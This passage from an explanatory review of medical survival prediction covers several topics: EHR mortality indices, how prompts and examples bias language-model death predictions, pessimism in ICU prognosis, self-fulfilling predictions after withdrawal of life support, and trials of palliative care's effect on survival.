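The outpatient figure comes from adults in general, as did Epic's 0.89 for the older index, so it may fall as far as the older figure did in a cancer clinic. Hospice is the harder test, because nearly everyone entering it is close to death. The AUROC there was 0.84 at 14 days, the same as for PiPS-B14, the British equation that uses bedside observations and a blood sample, though the patients were different.

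Epic's data consistently capture deaths in hospitals but may miss deaths at home, which could make the index underestimate patients' risk of dying. The researchers checked the model's calibration against the same incomplete records it learned from, so the check could not reveal an underestimate caused by missing deaths.

The other feature makes the estimates more pessimistic. If a simulated history stopped before the end of the period without a death, the researchers tried to extend it and discarded it if that failed. They never discarded a history that contained a death. Suppose 6 of the 60 histories include a death, 44 reach the end of the year without one and 10 stay incomplete. The estimate is then 6 out of 50, or 12%, although it would have been 10% if the 10 incomplete histories had all reached the end of the year without a death. Nagarathnam and colleagues do not report the size of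 either effect, and they say the model needs local validation and prospective studies before routine clinical use.

### Are language models optimistic?

Sharma and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on the Nottingham patients, using version 4.5 in March 2025. It saw a one-page summary of each case and estimated survival twice, first by drawing on published research and then by calculating the Tokuhashi score. The researchers used three bands: under six months, six to 12 months, and longer. Their table of results covers 99 patients:

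| Who predicted | Too long | Right | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 42 | 47 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, from published research | 44 | 36 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with the Tokuhashi score | 19 | 53 | 27 |
| Surgeons, with the Tokuhashi score | 17 | 49 | 33 |

Working from published research, ChatGPT was about as optimistic as the oncologists. Of the 55 patients who died within six months, it expected 37 to live longer, and the oncologists expected 38 to. When it used the score, its errors were more often too pessimistic, as the surgeons' were. The model and the patients were the same both times, so the bias came from the method. Published survival figures may describe fitter patients than those referred to Nottingham. An earlier report seems to have misled the head and neck surgeons in Rotterdam in a similar way. The differences in overall accuracy between the four methods could be due to chance.

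Wording alone can have as large an effect. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the hospital discharge summaries of patients with 11 kinds of cancer and asked whether each would die within 90 days. An earlier study had reported that such predictions improve when the model also sees the notes and outcomes of similar patients. Zhan and colleagues repeated the method and added three controls: a reworded question, examples chosen at random, and similar patients whose outcomes had been shuffled among them. In the test group, 16% of patients died:

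| What the model saw | Predicted to die | Correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary, original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Patient's summary, reworded question | 36% | 75.1% | 0.86 |
| Summary and five random patients | 18% | 82.7% | 0.81 |
| Summary and five similar patients | 18% | 82.8% | 0.82 |

The examples raised the share of correct answers, but the ranking was worse with them than with the reworded question, and examples from similar patients helped hardly more than random ones. The model had become less likely to predict death, which raises the share of correct answers when most patients survive. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct 83.6% of the time.

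The examples influenced the model mainly through the outcomes they showed. For nearly half of the patients, all five similar cases had the same outcome, almost always survival, and the model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples. Shuffling the outcomes among the five examples did not detectably worsen performance. A larger version of the model ranked patients better (0.87), but examples lowered its performance too.

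The probabilities were poor throughout. With examples, the Brier score was 0.144 (lower is better). Assigning each patient the average death rate for their cancer type would have scored about 0.13.

Tuning a model for accuracy can make its predictions too optimistic. When the researchers dropped the examples and instead chose the cutoff for each cancer that gave the most correct predictions in a separate set of patients, accuracy rose to 86.5%. But the model then predicted death for only 9% of patients, little more than half the true rate. A hospital that wanted to find dying patients would need a lower cutoff and would have to accept more wrong predictions.

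Both studies used models well behind the strongest now available. Newer models may rank patients better, but better ranking would not by itself remove a bias that comes from the question, the examples or the cutoff.

Systems that choose which parts of a record to read can match specialists. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that requests records step by step and updates a patient's probability of death after each. For a woman with a brain haemorrhage who died, the estimated risk of death within 30 days rose from 55% to 79% after the system read a scan report. For a man with the same diagnosis who survived, it fell from 60% to 8% after the system read notes that he was awake, oriented and obeying commands.

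The researchers compared the system with three intensive care clinicians on 72 cases, choosing many that it had got wrong. After they adjusted for that choice, its AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the clinicians. The clinicians had every record, while the system had typically processed about half.

In 20 of the 33 cases where the index's 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too, so as a second opinion it would often have agreed with a doctor's mistake. Bao and colleagues compare how well the index and the clinicians ranked patients, which can't show whether either predicted survival or death too often.

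## Prognosis in intensive care: pessimistic doctors and self-fulfilling predictions

Doctors who refer patients to hospice tend to overestimate how long they will live, but doctors in intensive care often underestimate their patients' survival. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) studied 961 patients on ventilators in Austria, France and Switzerland. Soon after ventilation began, a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor each marked the patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100.

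The staff ranked patients at least as well as statistical models did, with AUROCs of 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for senior doctors, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for models that combined the patients' measurements. But their survival estimates were too low. Among patients given a 60% chance or less, survival was about 20 percentage points higher than predicted, so about half of patients given a 30% chance survived. The gap was similar for doctors and nurses, across hospitals, and for older and younger patients.

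An earlier British study found the same pessimism over 180 days, the period that the Penn score covers. Wildman, Sanderson and colleagues (2007), in *Implications of prognostic pessimism in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, asked admitting doctors about 832 patients with severe attacks of COPD, a chronic lung disease, or asthma:

| Patients | Predicted survival to 180 days | Actual survival |
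|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 62% |
| Fifth with the lowest predictions | 10% | 40% |
| Tenth with the lowest predictions | about 3% | about 36% |

Any imprecise forecast would produce some of the gap in the bottom rows, because selecting the lowest predictions also selects cases where doctors estimated too low. This can't explain the 13-point gap across all patients.

Wildman and colleagues suggest that scarce beds may have encouraged this pessimism, since doctors who have to turn patients away may find it easier to believe that those patients would have died anyway. The study didn't test this idea. It also included only admitted patients, and Wildman and colleagues expected doctors to be even more pessimistic about those they refused.

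Not every study of intensive care has found pessimism; the 1993 study mentioned earlier did not. Clinicians also don't always lean strongly towards optimism near the end of life. In *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, a study of urgent care records, clinicians overestimated survival for 23% of patients and underestimated it for 15%.

A correction designed for hospice doctors would do harm in the intensive care units that Boeck and colleagues studied. Suppose a hospital taught its staff to subtract 20 percentage points from every survival estimate. If a patient's true chance of survival was 50% and the doctor's estimate was 30%, the corrected estimate would be 10%, and doctors might stop treatment because of it.

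A score fitted to the right patients could correct both optimistic and pessimistic errors. Boeck and colleagues grouped patients by the staff's estimates and then by SAPS II, a standard intensive care severity score. Within each band of staff estimates, patients with low-risk SAPS II scores survived more often than those with high-risk scores. But a system like Penn's, which alerts doctors only to high-risk patients, would not tell an intensive care doctor that a patient was doing better than expected.

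### How a prediction fulfils itself

Boeck and colleagues did not know which patients had treatment withheld or withdrawn. If staff stopped treating some of those they expected to die, the resulting deaths made the estimates look more accurate, and the true gap was wider than 20 points.

A self-fulfilling prediction changes treatment in a way that helps bring about the predicted outcome. Suppose a score flags 100 intensive care patients as likely to die. With continued treatment, 80 would die and 20 would live, so the score's positive predictive value is 80%. If doctors trust the score and withdraw life support from everyone, all 100 die and the positive predictive value rises to 100%, even though the score is no better at identifying who could survive. Following the score caused 20 of the deaths, but the records don't show which ones.

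If the hospital then refits the score to these records, the predicted risk for similar patients will rise from 80% to nearly 100%, which gives doctors even less reason to treat them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that decides who may have ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model excludes stem-cell transplant patients because their predicted chance of survival is below 10%, their survival may fall further. Doctors would also not find out if better ECMO equipment had made the treatment worthwhile for these patients.

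A prediction can fulfil itself only if doctors believe it and act on it, so the scores that doctors ignored in the heart failure and Dutch emergency trials could not have done so. Automation bias would make self-fulfilling predictions more likely. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the example, withdrawing treatment changed the outcome for 20 patients and only the manner and timing of death for 80. Doctors can't learn from either group whether the prediction was right, because they never see what would have happened with treatment.

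*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Learning from these patients would help only if there are enough of them, and doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than their scores suggested.

### Good accuracy with worse care

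van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can keep or improve its AUROC after a hospital starts using it, even though its use harms patients. In their setup, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, *X*. The model gives each patient a probability of survival, *f*(*X*), and doctors treat only patients for whom *f*(*X*) is above a threshold, λ. The proof requires four conditions:

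- before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one;
- with the model, they treat one of the two groups and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same;
- in both groups, some patients survive and some die, before and after.

If the treatment improves survival in both groups, the AUROC can't fall when doctors start using the model. If doctors previously treated everyone, using the model also does harm, because the group with the worse prognosis loses a useful treatment. The result holds whether the model's original AUROC was high or low.

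Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the problem with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
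|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The policy causes 20 deaths and raises the model's AUROC, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. If doctors instead give an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously had none, more of them survive, the groups' outcomes become more alike, and the AUROC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then drop a policy that was saving lives.

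A calibration check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setup, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if each group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment has no effect in the groups where it changed. Poor calibration after deployment therefore doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. If the hospital recalibrated the model to predict 20%, the model would pass the check, but the harm would continue.

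Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. The Penn score uses hundreds of inputs, and doctors at Penn did not treat all patients alike before they had the score. The proof shows that harm can go unnoticed but does not establish how often this happens, although the researchers' simulations produced the same pattern with moderate treatment effects. The researchers recommend randomly assigning groups of clinicians to work with or without the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

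### Missing outcomes after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and doctors have to judge whether the brain will recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, an invented 62-year-old patient. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his family and doctor agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but nobody will ever know if the prognosis was wrong.

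Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often pessimistic predictions are self-fulfilling. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery unknown. For 867 of them, doctors had limited or withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, but the researchers included them in this group because unrecorded decisions might have limited their treatment too.

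Three or four specialists, from a group of 38, reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, but all of them did in only 15.9%. The median estimate was below 1%, and in 85.8% of cases every specialist put the chance below 10%. The 63.8% therefore does not mean that most of these patients would probably have recovered.

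The estimates are uncertain because the specialists knew that the patients had died, and had formed their own judgement in hospitals where withdrawing life support keeps doctors from discovering mistaken prognoses. Without such estimates, though, the data show only that between 26% and 86% of all the patients had the potential for a good outcome, depending on whether none or all of the 1,431 could have recovered.

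The timing of withdrawals is one reason for concern. Half of those for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours.

Careful testing seems to make mistakes rare among patients with the clearest signs of brain damage. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually waited at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor test results, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. The risk of mistakes may be greater when test results are unclear. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

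Researchers can also separate the prediction from the decision to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which an outside doctor assesses patients who are still unconscious at least 72 hours after enrolling. This doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawing life support.

The missing outcomes also distort computer models. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the specialists' estimates in place of the missing outcomes of 1,429 patients, and had known outcomes for another 1,068. If developers count every death after withdrawal as a failure to recover, the model mostly learns when doctors tend to withdraw treatment. If they leave those patients out, it learns from a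 group in which 68% recovered.

Shen and colleagues trained neural networks that gave different weight to the specialists' estimates:

| Weight on specialists' estimates | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists' estimates, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

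The AUROCs are almost identical, but families would get very different predictions depending on the model. The model trained only on known outcomes predicted a far higher chance of recovery than the specialists did for patients who had died. The model that followed the specialists most closely predicted a low chance even for patients who had recovered. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.218 that comes from giving everyone with a known outcome a 68% chance. Nobody knows which model was more accurate for the patients whose outcomes are missing, because the specialists may be too pessimistic as well.

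### Does the worry apply to terminal illness?

A flag that leads to a conversation or palliative care can fulfil a prediction of death only if the conversation or the care shortens life. Randomised trials provide little evidence that palliative care does. *Association Between Palliative Care and Patient and Caregiver Outcomes* (Kavalieratos, Corbelli and colleagues, 2016) pooled survival data from seven trials with 2,184 patients. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate with palliative care divided by the rate without it, was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.17). Cochrane's *Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer* (2017) found a ratio of 0.85 (0.56 to 1.28) in four trials with 800 patients, but rated this evidence very low certainty.

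These intervals are compatible with some harm, but not with an effect as large as that of withdrawing a ventilator. For a patient with a 30% risk of dying within 180 days, palliative care would change the risk to about 27% (confidence interval 22% to 34%) if Kavalieratos and colleagues' ratio applied throughout that time. In the Tennessee trial, too, about as many patients died within 24 weeks with default referral as without it.

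Some trials found that patients who had early palliative care lived longer. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* (2026) describes a 2010 trial by Temel and colleagues, in which lung cancer patients who had early palliative care lived a median of 2.7 months longer. In the ENABLE III trial, 63% of patients who started palliative care early were alive after a year, compared with 48% of those who started about three months later. However, the overall survival difference in ENABLE III was not statistically significant, according to *Timing Matters* (Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 trials. If palliative care does lengthen life, a score that triggers it will slightly overestimate deaths, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction.

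A conversation can lead a patient to stop chemotherapy, which blurs the distinction between talking and treating. Less chemotherapy near death was among the clearest effects of the Penn and Tennessee trials. *Are We Losing the Final Fight against Cancer?* reports that in the 2010 lung cancer trial, 33% of patients with early palliative care had aggressive care at the end of life, compared with 54% of the others. The patients with early palliative care still lived longer, which suggests that the treatment they avoided was doing them little good.

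*Comparison of patient-reported outcomes and healthcare utilization between metastatic colorectal cancer patients* supports the same conclusion. Patients who had palliative care alongside drug treatment had about a quarter of the odds of receiving chemotherapy in their last 30 days of life, and median survival was similar (19.1 months against 18.3). But doctors chose who had palliative care rather than assigning it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

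Counting chemotherapy in the last weeks of life has the same flaw as the cardiac arrest records. The count includes only patients who died, so it leaves out anyone whose late chemotherapy worked. A patient who died sooner because treatment stopped would count as having avoided aggressive care. Researchers can detect that harm only by comparing survival among all flagged patients, including those who lived.

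Hospice blurs the distinction further because Medicare does not cover other treatment alongside it. Many patients would choose hospice even with a perfectly accurate prognosis. A wrong prediction harms a patient who enters hospice because a score understated the benefit of a new drug, but not one who accepts a shorter life for more comfort.

Doctors also use some cancer scores to decide on treatment. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Doctors use the Tokuhashi score, which underestimated the survival of many of the Nottingham patients, in a similar way to decide on spinal surgery. When a patient dies without the drug or the operation, the death appears to confirm the score, just as Hans's death appears to confirm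 his prognosis.
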